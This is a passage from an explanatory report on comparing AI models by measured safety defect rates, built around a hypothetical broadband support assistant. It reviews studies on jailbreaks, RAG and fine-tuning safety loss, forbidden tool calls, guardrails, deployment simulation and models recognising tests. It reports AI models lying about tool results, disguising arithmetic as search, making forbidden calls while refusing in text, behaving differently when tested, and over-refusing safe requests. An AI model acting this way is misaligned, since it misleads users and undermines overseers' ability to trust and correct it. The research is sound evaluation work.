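The 1% for jailbreak attempts is also questionable. It is the share of WildChat queries that follow any jailbreak pattern, and Yu and colleagues use it as a proxy for the share that are both jailbreaks and about copyrighted material. People use jailbreaks for many other purposes. If one in ten jailbreak attempts were for copyrighted text, the estimate would fall to about $1,360. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out users who ask for song lyrics without a jailbreak. Microsoft's simulated users got lyrics from Model 2 in 17.9% of the conversations in its song test, about 30 times the failure rate used here. The models and tests differ, but a company would need to include ordinary requests in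 its estimate, using a defect rate measured on them.

The 0.2% for legal claims comes from two sources, TRAC, which compiles US court records, and Lumen, a database of requests to remove online material. Neither includes infringements that nobody noticed. A publisher can find a pirated song on a public website, but only one user may see a lyric in a private chat, so the chance of a claim over a given failure could be much lower than 0.2%. However, a publisher can also prompt the chatbot, collect hundreds of examples and sue over all of them at once. The number of claims would then have little to do with the number of failures, so it would be wrong to estimate claims by multiplying failures by a fixed percentage.

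These problems matter less when a company is choosing between models. All the factors except the failure rate describe the platform, its users and the courts, so they stay the same for each candidate. A model with half the failure rate would have half the expected cost, whatever the correct values for the other factors. The dollar figure matters when the company decides how much to pay for the improvement. Halving a $13,600 cost saves $6,800 a year, which wouldn't justify paying $50,000 more for the safer model, but halving a $175,000 cost would.

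### Does harm divide into failure rates?

A more basic objection comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that deals with accidents in complex systems such as aircraft. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, defines it as "the management of hazards" (quoted in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, 2025). In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the software. On this view, analysts can't calculate a system's safety by combining its components' failure rates.

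Leveson argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. For example, the broadband company might change its cancellation terms but forget to update the help page. The assistant would then find the page and accurately repeat the old terms. The customer would be misinformed, but a groundedness test would count the answer as correct because it follows from the documents. The error would therefore add nothing to the estimate of expected harm.

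The factors can also affect one another. Suppose the company expects 200 wrong answers a month, and its staff can usually correct them before they cause much harm. If all 200 come on one evening, during an outage that the help pages don't cover, the phone lines will be busy and many customers will act on the wrong answers before staff can correct them. The number of defects is the same, but their average severity is higher because they arrived together.

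Dobbe gives a more troubling example in predictive policing. Even if developers adjust a model so that its predictions meet a statistical definition of fairness, police will make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol more heavily. Data from those arrests may then go into training the next model. Last year's exposure and defect rates would predict harm poorly in such a system, because using the model changes both.

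For reasons like these, Dobbe argues that AI systems are too complex to analyse piece by piece, but not random enough to study purely through statistics. He objects to relying on low probabilities because they don't guarantee that a system will stay out of dangerous states. He proposes identifying those states and designing the system to prevent them. For the broadband company, one such state is a customer relying on a contract term that the company won't honour. The company could require the assistant to show the current contract wording whenever it discusses cancellation, and make one person responsible for keeping that wording up to date. It could see the value of either measure without knowing how often the model invents a term.

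Yu and colleagues also call for assessments of whole systems, and they present their copyright figure only as an illustrative, order-of-magnitude estimate. Such estimates can still be useful because readers can see the assumptions behind them and which factors matter most. The paper states both its jailbreak figure and its average for damages, so readers can criticise them. A company that merely called its copyright risk "low" would also be making assumptions about these things, but nobody else could check them.

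However, an estimate can expose only the assumptions behind the categories it includes. The outdated help page would be missing from the broadband company's table, and refining the exposure figures would not reveal it. The company should therefore look for hazards in the whole product first, as Dobbe recommends, and use the results to decide which categories to test. His objection also weakens an estimate of total harm more than it weakens a comparison between models. An outdated help page would mislead customers whichever model read it, so it adds to the total but may not affect the choice of model. It would affect the choice if one model was more likely to notice the page's date and warn the customer.

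### What the estimate can support

This calculation is most useful for the second of the four claims that someone might make from a lower defect rate, that a model will fail less often in this product. It also extends that claim from the number of failures to the harm they do. The evidence is strongest when one model has the lowest expected harm across all plausible values for exposure and severity.

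The third claim, that the product will fail at about a given rate, needs better evidence. The company would have to measure exposure in its own customers' requests, and defect rates on a representative sample of those requests with the intended guardrails in place. It could then compare the predicted rate with defects in production. Without that evidence, an estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, as the copyright example shows. The fourth claim, that the product is safe enough to release, also depends on how much harm the company is willing to accept and whether it has missed any hazards.

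The broadband company can test its preference for Model A by changing its guesses. In the original estimate, Model A saves £400 a month on unsupported statements compared with Model C and costs about £30 more in the other two categories. If awkward questions were only a tenth as common as the company thought, the saving would be £40, and Model A would still be slightly ahead. In the prompt-by-prompt comparison, the 95% interval for the gap in unsupported statements ran from 0.4 to 3.6 points. A true gap of 0.4 points would reduce the saving to £80, which is still more than £30. If both were true, the saving would be £8 and Model C would be ahead, but only by about £22 a month, so the company could reasonably choose between them on price.

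## What the rest of the product changes

A customer writes to the broadband company's assistant: "I've split up with my partner and moved out. Can you cancel our broadband without a fee, and tell me where he's living now?" The account is in the partner's name. The assistant could get this wrong by inventing a right to cancel, disclosing the partner's address, or both.

In most benchmarks, the model would receive that message and little else. In the product, it also receives the company's standing instructions, some help pages, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The company may have trained the model further, and a filter or a member of staff may block or change the reply before the customer sees it. Each of these can change the defect rate, but they matter to the choice of model only if they change some candidates' rates differently from others'.

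### System instructions

A product's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, cover the model's role, its tools and the format of its answers. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked system prompts, found that they consist mostly of such operational detail, with much less about values or refusals. But adding to a prompt can change what a model declines to do, which matters to a company that wants its assistant to turn down requests for song lyrics, for example. *OffTopicEval* (2025) lengthened a system prompt from one paragraph to eight. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on relevant requests stayed between 96% and 99%, but refusals of off-topic requests varied much more, and the effect depended on the model.

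A stricter prompt could make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it could just make the model refuse more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. They then calculated two quantities from H, the share of unsafe requests that a model refused, and F, the share of safe requests that it refused:

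discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it refuses more requests of both kinds.

The average c was 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering and 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. For a model with a near-average d′ of 2.4, this change raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. The choice of model affected d′ far more (0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum) than the kind of prompt did (0.08). More detailed prompts increased refusals without reliably improving d′.

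A company can therefore make almost any candidate more cautious by rewriting the system prompt, but probably can't make a model much better at recognising harmful requests that way. This is a good reason to compare candidates on both kinds of refusal under the same system prompt. The evidence is weaker for the most advanced models, because the three in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests each. Also, a small model classified the responses, and a person who checked 105 of them agreed with the final labels on 72.

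### Retrieved documents

Before the model replies about cancellation, the company's software searches the help pages and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG seems likely to make a model safer, since the model can base its answer on pages that somebody has checked.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested that assumption on 11 models. They asked each model 5,592 harmful questions, first with no documents and then with the five paragraphs of English Wikipedia that best matched the question. When they supplied the paragraphs, they also told the model to use nothing else. They used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the responses.

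These are the shares of responses that it judged unsafe. The middle column combines the paper's separate rates for safe and unsafe documents, weighted by how often each occurred:

| Model | No documents | With documents | With documents, all five safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
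| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-medium | 3.5% | 13.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 37.1% | 35.0% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 38.8% | 36.7% |

Eight of the 11 models became markedly less safe with documents, all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma and Zephyr. Zephyr was already very unsafe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B have the same rate without documents, so a buyer would have no reason to prefer either, but Llama 3 8B's rate is about nine times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's when documents are added. Llama 3 8B is also no longer safer than Llama 3 70B, which had six times its rate without documents.

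Gemma's low rate with documents is misleading. When An and colleagues asked harmless questions that the documents did answer, Gemma refused 22% of them and answered only 42.5% correctly, while the other models answered between 64% and 78% correctly. Gemma often replied that the documents contained nothing relevant. A company that chose it for its safety with documents would get an assistant that often failed to answer questions covered by the company's help pages.

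#### Why safe documents weren't enough

Most of Llama 3 8B's unsafe responses (81.8%) followed documents that the researchers' classifiers had judged safe, so dangerous information in Wikipedia doesn't explain most of them. Harmful documents made unsafe answers more likely, raising the model's rate to 31.5%, but they appeared for only 5.3% of the questions.

An and colleagues read a sample of these responses and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use, as when it turned a passage on countering climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In other cases, it ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful material from its training. Telling the models that they could also use their own knowledge made little difference to the rates of unsafe responses.

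The researchers suspect that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse plain questions, and that a request to summarise sources doesn't trigger the same refusals. They didn't test this explanation directly. Their comparison changed the instructions along with the documents, so the documents may not account for the whole increase.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled the documents more closely. It gave five small open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. Every model gave harmful responses most often when the document contained the answer and least often with random documents, so extra text alone doesn't explain the problem.

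The documents on the same topic affected the models differently. Three models returned to roughly their original rate or below it, and Phi-4's rate rose slightly. Qwen 2.5 became clearly more harmful than it was without documents. It was the third safest of the five models with no documents and the least safe with either kind of relevant document.

Most of the broadband company's help pages would be irrelevant to a question about weapons, like the random documents, so retrieval might even reduce harmful answers on such subjects. But a question about getting into a neighbour's router is closer to the pages' subject, and the choice of model could matter more there.

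Retrieval also affects the company's main concern, unsupported statements. In another of An and colleagues' tests, models received irrelevant documents with an instruction to use only those. Phi-3-medium still answered 28.8% of the questions correctly, which required drawing on its own knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 1.9% and Llama 3 8B for 0.3%. A model that fills gaps this way might tell the customer about a cancellation right that some other company offers. Llama 3 8B looks poor in the test of harmful questions and excellent in this one, so the company would need both results.

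### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. The broadband company might fine-tune its model on several thousand of its best support chats to give the assistant the right tone. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the developer's published defect rate no longer describes the model the company is using.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can make it less safe. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on general-purpose instruction data, and both then gave more harmful responses. As few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety, according to earlier work cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a similar loss of safety in Llama 2 and Mistral after training on maths problems, sentiment labels and code. One explanation is that new training overwrites some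 of what the model learned during safety training.

The size of the loss is hard to predict. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on two harmless datasets. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements such as the order of the examples. They tested the models on 440 unsafe requests, and every fine-tuned model complied with more of them than the original had. In the most variable case, compliance ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. If the company fine-tuned two candidates once each, a gap of a few points between them could be due to chance.

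Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Its safety fell much less, which suggests that the new content, rather than the training procedure, causes most of the loss of safety.

A model that starts out safer may keep some of its advantage after fine-tuning. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) compared versions of Llama 2 that had received different safety training. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the share of harmful responses rose from 3.3% to 32.3% for a version trained on all 7,700 safety examples, and from 21.7% to 56.3% for one trained on a random 1,000. The first version was still safer, but the ratio between the two rates fell from more than six to less than two. A third version, trained on the 1,000 safety examples least similar to the fine-tuning data, rose from 21.3% to 45.3%. Two candidates with the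 same published rate can therefore differ by several percentage points once a company has fine-tuned them.

### Long conversations and other languages

In a long conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of its input, so an assistant that invents a cancellation term in its third reply may repeat it in its ninth. Tests with isolated questions can't detect this kind of repeated error.

The controlled evidence mostly concerns long inputs rather than long conversations. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) lengthened the user-supplied text while keeping its meaning almost unchanged. This had little effect on Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo, but the harmful response rates of Llama 2 and Llama 3 rose considerably as the text approached their maximum input length. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's random documents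 also made the input longer without making the models less safe. Length alone is probably a minor problem for most models, but neither experiment tested a customer who keeps pressing for the partner's address over 20 messages.

Language can matter because a model may have had less safety training in one language than in another. That may be one reason two models swapped grades between AILuminate's English and French results, though the prompts also differed. A grader or a guardrail may also miss more defects in a language it handles less well, so a cleaner comparison would use translations of the same prompts and have people check the grader in both languages. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, recommends prompts that reflect local language, culture and regulations, because tests written mainly for English speakers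 can miss these.

### Tools

If the assistant can cancel contracts, a defect can lead it to cancel one wrongly. The model writes a structured request with a function name and an account number, and the company's software carries it out. Staff can correct a misleading sentence later, but by the time they reverse a cancellation, the partner may have lost his broadband. A model can also refuse in its written reply and still make the request.

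Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for this in six models. They gave each model simulated tools in fields such as finance, education and law, then asked for things it should not do. Fixed rules, rather than another model, identified forbidden tool calls. The system prompt was neutral, included a reminder to check authorisation, or encouraged the model to use its tools. These are the shares of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call:

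| Model | Neutral | With safety reminder | Encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first every time, but the order below it changed. Grok fell from second to fifth when the prompt included the safety reminder, and DeepSeek rose from last to second when the prompt encouraged tool use. Even with the reminder, in 219 runs the model attempted a forbidden call but refused in its final written answer.

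Much of Claude's lead came from using tools less, with no tool calls in 74% of the neutral runs. In neutral runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek's improvement also came mostly from making fewer calls. The broadband company should therefore check that a candidate with few forbidden calls still makes the legitimate ones, or customers won't be able to cancel their own contracts.

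In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when they can use tools. They gave five open models matching requests with and without tools. Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat (75% and 76%). When tools were available, Qwen made an unsafe call for 52% of the requests it had refused in chat, compared with 23% for Llama. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 10%, but it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for fewer harmless requests than Llama did (40%, compared with 83%). The requests with tools named the tools explicitly, which may account for some of the difference from chat.

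Some evidence suggests that refusal training in text can carry over to tool use. In a small experiment, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful text requests and then measured how often they called a tool when given harmful requests. The rate fell by 20 to 62 percentage points in three models, but the same training made two others stop using the tool for harmless requests. Each result came from a single training run. A low defect rate in chat is a reason to shortlist a model for an assistant with tools, but a weak basis for ranking it against other models.

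### Guardrails and human review

Before the reply reaches the customer, it may pass through a guardrail. Foundry's safety ranking, for example, leaves this stage out by switching the platform's guardrails off. A guardrail's effect depends on how many of a particular model's defects it catches:

residual defect rate = model's defect rate × share of its defects that the guardrail misses

Here is an invented example, with new rates for Models A and B:

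| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Defect rate without the filter | 4% | 1% |
| Share of defects that the filter catches | 90% | 40% |
| Residual defect rate | 4% × 10% = 0.4% | 1% × 60% = 0.6% |

Model B's defect rate is a quarter of Model A's without the filter, but Model A's is lower with it. An average catch rate would hide this reversal. If each model gives 10,000 responses, they produce 500 defects in total, and the filter catches 400, or 80%. Applying 80% to both models would wrongly predict that Model B is still safer, with a residual defect rate of 0.2% compared with 0.8% for Model A.

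The filter might catch fewer of Model B's defects because Model B's developer has already trained away the obvious ones, and those that remain are subtle enough to get past a filter too. Many filters are also language models, which may have learned from examples similar to the candidate's and may miss similar defects. Yu and colleagues point out that risk assessment in engineering accounts for dependencies between failures, whereas benchmarks typically report a simple rate for each test.

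Filters also differ in the subjects they cover. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three safety classifiers on the same responses. These are the shares that each one flagged as unsafe:

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

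Google's ShieldGemma flagged more responses than Llama Guard overall, but almost none about fraud. The researchers used it to check for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, so fraud may fall outside its rules. ShieldGemma would do little for a model whose remaining defects were mostly about fraud, even if its average catch rate were high. The table reports how often the classifiers flagged responses, not how often they were right, so it can't show which is best.

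None of the three is likely to flag an invented cancellation right, because such a statement is polite and mentions nothing dangerous. Goh and colleagues give a similar example, in which a company wants its refunds chatbot to decline any discussion of self-harm but a general safety classifier passes a sympathetic answer. The broadband company would need a guardrail that compares each reply with the contract, and would have to measure how many correct replies it blocked.

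Guardrails can also act on tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira added rules that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. With the neutral prompt, the share of runs that leaked personal data after a forbidden call fell by 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM-4.7. The models did not detectably attempt fewer forbidden calls, though the experiment could have missed a drop of less than about 10 points. The rules helped the worst models most, so they narrowed the gap between the candidates.

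Human review, like a filter, catches some defects more reliably than others. An employee who approves every cancellation would probably notice that the customer isn't the account holder, but might miss an invented cancellation term, which looks real unless they check the contract. Reviewers also see only the conversations the company sends them, so if a filter chooses those conversations, reviewers will miss any defect the filter misses. The experiments on retrieval and tools had no reviewers, so a company can't use them to estimate how many defects its staff would catch.

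### When the ranking survives

Some parts of a product have the same effect whichever model the company chooses, so they don't change how the candidates rank. For example, Goh and colleagues note that requiring users to log in can reduce risk even when an application scores badly in tests. If the assistant could open only the logged-in customer's account, it couldn't cancel the partner's contract or look up his address, whichever model it used.

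The same is true of a filter that catches an equal share of every model's defects. A filter reverses the order only if it misses a larger share of the better model's defects, and the ratio between the missed shares exceeds the ratio between the models' defect rates. In the invented example, the filter misses 60% of Model B's defects and 10% of Model A's, a ratio of 6, while the ratio between their defect rates is 4. If Model B's defect rate had been 0.5%, the ratio between the rates would have been 8, and Model B would have stayed ahead with a residual rate of 0.3%.

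The models' safety ranking also stayed fairly stable when documents were added. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for safest without documents and was the safest with them, and the same three models came last both times. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. The results for Qwen 2.5 show that this pattern may not hold for a particular pair of models, but a model that does very badly on its own is unlikely to be the best choice in a product.

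A better model also gives some protection when a guardrail fails. Suppose the filter in the invented example sometimes goes down, and the assistant keeps answering without it. While the filter is down, Model A's defect rate returns to 4% and Model B's to 1%. If more than about 6% of responses bypass the filter, Model B has the lower defect rate overall.

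## Do test comparisons predict behaviour in production?

Every estimate for the broadband assistant has relied on an assumption about how test results carry over to real customers. The direct way to check that assumption is to predict a defect rate before release and compare it with the rate afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for models that run ChatGPT. They checked whether they could predict if each defect rate would rise or fall when a new model replaced an old one, and what the new rate would be.

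### Replaying old conversations

Their method is deployment simulation. Suppose the broadband company already has an assistant and wants to replace its model. A customer once asked the old assistant about a bill, read the answer, and then asked whether moving house would end her contract. The company can delete the old model's second answer, give the rest of the conversation to the candidate model, and see what it writes instead. The full procedure has six steps:

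1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message (this part is the prefix) and delete everything after it.
3. Have the candidate write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
4. Search the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of defect, then fix a grading rule for every kind worth tracking.
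5. Grade the responses and record the defect rates as forecasts.
6. After release, apply the same grading rules to real responses and compare the rates.

Because the prefixes are sampled at random, the company doesn't have to guess how often awkward questions arise. If one customer message in ten is awkward, about one prefix in ten will be too. But each forecast covers a single response, so it misses anything that happens because customers react differently to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

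### What OpenAI compared

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, which reason before they answer. All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. The study would therefore not have covered an assistant like the broadband company's.

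GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content, and nine were behaviours such as lying about what a tool had returned.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was to assume that the new model's rates would equal the old model's. The other used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company uses this set for launch decisions and for system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The set covers only nine of the 20 categories, and all nine are types of disallowed content.

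### Predicting which way a rate will move

Nine categories and three launches (GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) give 27 cases in which both methods predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. In 13 of them, the rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The last two columns show how often each method got the direction right:

| Change in production | Cases | Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
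| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All cases | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

Williams and colleagues emphasise the first row, in which simulation was right in 92% of cases and the Challenging Prompts in 54%. They also report that simulation was right 84% of the time across all 20 categories, apparently for changes of the same size. Their emphasis is reasonable because large changes matter most, but a company choosing a model can't know which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. That depends on the production data it is trying to predict. The last row is a better guide to how far it could trust a forecast, and the gap between the methods is much smaller there.

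Even in the first row, the two methods differed in only five cases, and simulation was right in all five. If the methods were equally good, all five differences would favour the same one about 6% of the time. Three of the five concern extremism, where no model had failed on any of the Challenging Prompts, so the prompts predicted no change and were marked wrong each time. Simulation correctly predicted that extremism would become more common with GPT-5.1, but its estimate rose only from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 responses. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven.

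Simulation's one wrong prediction was that sexual content, a common category, would become rarer with GPT-5.2. Its rate in production rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI reports that the 60 forecasts of individual rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale.

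These figures are less impressive beside the simplest alternative. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that puts fabricated facts far above extremism will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the paper's figures for each category give a median error of about 1.5 times for simulation and also about 1.5 times for assuming that nothing would change. Here are six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 responses:

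| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method at its best. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. Someone relying on the old rate would have missed the increase.

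The worst prediction is in the last row, for calculator hacking, which means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it to the user as a search. GPT-5.4 did this about 21 times as often as simulation predicted. Assuming the rate would not change would also have been wrong, but only by a factor of about three.

To compare the methods overall, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result:

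score = −[k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)] ÷ n

Here p is the predicted rate, n is the number of responses sampled after release, and k is the number that the grader flagged. A lower score is better. Simulation beat the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no support for an advantage (p-value 0.6567). Common behaviours dominate this average. Simulation would have come out ahead if fabricated facts were excluded, and much further behind if lying about tools were excluded. The score also does not account for severity, so a company that cared most about a rare but serious defect could reasonably weigh the results differently.

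Simulation scored better than the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (overall p = 0.0469). The prompts don't give a production rate directly, so the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results from the three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so a company with results from more models might get better predictions from the same prompts.

The p-values also changed as the team revised its work. They registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and replaced them on 20 April with forecasts from an improved simulation. They looked at the production results only after that. They then found two mistakes in their inputs, both of which had favoured simulation, and corrected them:

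| Version | p-value against the old rate | p-value against the Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, results still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the inputs | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the first row contains forecasts made before release, and neither of its results is significant. Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 is not confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. Publishing all three versions makes the study more credible, though it also shows how fragile the advantage is.

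### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because users start asking for different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs in production. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses to its own production conversations. The requests then matched exactly, so any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation or from chance.

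The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If it had matched production perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main problem, which it has since fixed, was running the models through different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. A company that tests a model through one supplier's service and releases it through another's could have a similar problem.

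Simulating both models and comparing the two results can reduce such errors. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 56.0 in production but only 37.6 in simulation, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5. That forecast is about a third lower than GPT-5.2's production rate but almost the same as its simulated rate. In production, GPT-5.4's rate was 63.4, slightly higher than GPT-5.2's, so comparing the two simulated rates gave a much closer prediction of the change. If the simulation makes both rates too low by a similar factor, the ratio between them can still be about right. For the same reason, the broadband company should replay its old conversations with its current model as well as every candidate, even though it already has the current model's real answers.

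Defect rates also change when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt and in what people ask. The most recent conversations may therefore give better forecasts than several months' worth. A company also can't attribute every change after a launch to the new model. If the broadband assistant's defect rate rises in the week of a major outage, the old model might have done just as badly.

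### What the 54% shows about benchmarks

The score of 54% looks close to chance, but the study doesn't show that safety benchmarks in general predict poorly, because the Challenging Prompts differ from most published benchmarks in how OpenAI chose them. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the result more broadly, reporting that the new method predicts errors more accurately than "standard safety tests".

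Prompts on which earlier models failed are good for checking whether a developer has fixed known problems, but they can miss new ones. For example, an old model might give hateful replies to requests written in slang, while a new model handles slang well but gives hateful replies when summarising long documents. A test set built from the old model's failures would contain plenty of slang and few long documents, so the new model would look better even if it gave hateful replies more often in production. A benchmark with a broader range of prompts might avoid this problem, though it could have others. The study didn't compare results from HarmBench, AILuminate or Microsoft's simulated conversations with behaviour in production.

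All four models also came from OpenAI, and in more than half of the 27 cases their production defect rates differed by less than a factor of 1.5. A buyer often faces larger differences, such as the one between GPT-5 and Grok-4 on HarmBench. A test that can't reliably rank two versions of GPT-5 may still correctly rank models that far apart, but the study doesn't show that it would, since it includes no models from other companies.

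Simulation may also look more accurate than it is, because the same grader, with the same instructions, produced both the forecasts and the production rates. The study therefore tests only how well simulation predicts the grader's verdicts. If the grader detects only half of all hateful replies, the predicted and observed rates will both be half the true rate and will still agree.

Finally, the researchers tested their own method on private data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The public registration and the corrections that were unfavourable to them reduce this concern, but a test by another company, on other models, would be stronger evidence.

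The study is a good reason not to choose between two similar models by their failure rates on a set of known hard cases. It is weak evidence about other kinds of benchmark, and it doesn't justify ignoring a very bad result on one.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test because it detects that it is being tested, so its defect rate could be higher in production. OpenAI says this awareness has already affected the results of some behaviour tests.

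Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by giving transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of purpose-built tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Tests were often recognisable from their formatting, for example when a prompt read like an exam question. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

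A model may recognise a test when asked but not raise the possibility unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The reasoning explicitly discussed whether the model was in a test of its behaviour in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from tests built to provoke misbehaviour, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. A model that monitored the reasoning also classified such thoughts as affecting GPT-5.2's decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations.

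These were mostly tests of coding, mathematics and scheming (pursuing hidden aims), and the comparison included no chat benchmark such as HarmBench. Test recognition also probably doesn't explain why the Challenging Prompts predicted so poorly, because they come from real conversations. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a candidate from another company would see replies in a different style from its own, which might help it recognise the test.

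### Replaying conversations that use tools

An assistant that can look up bills or cancel contracts is harder to simulate. The candidate model may try to look up an account that the old model never opened, so the old conversation contains no result to return. The candidate can't safely use the live system either, because it might cancel a real customer's contract.

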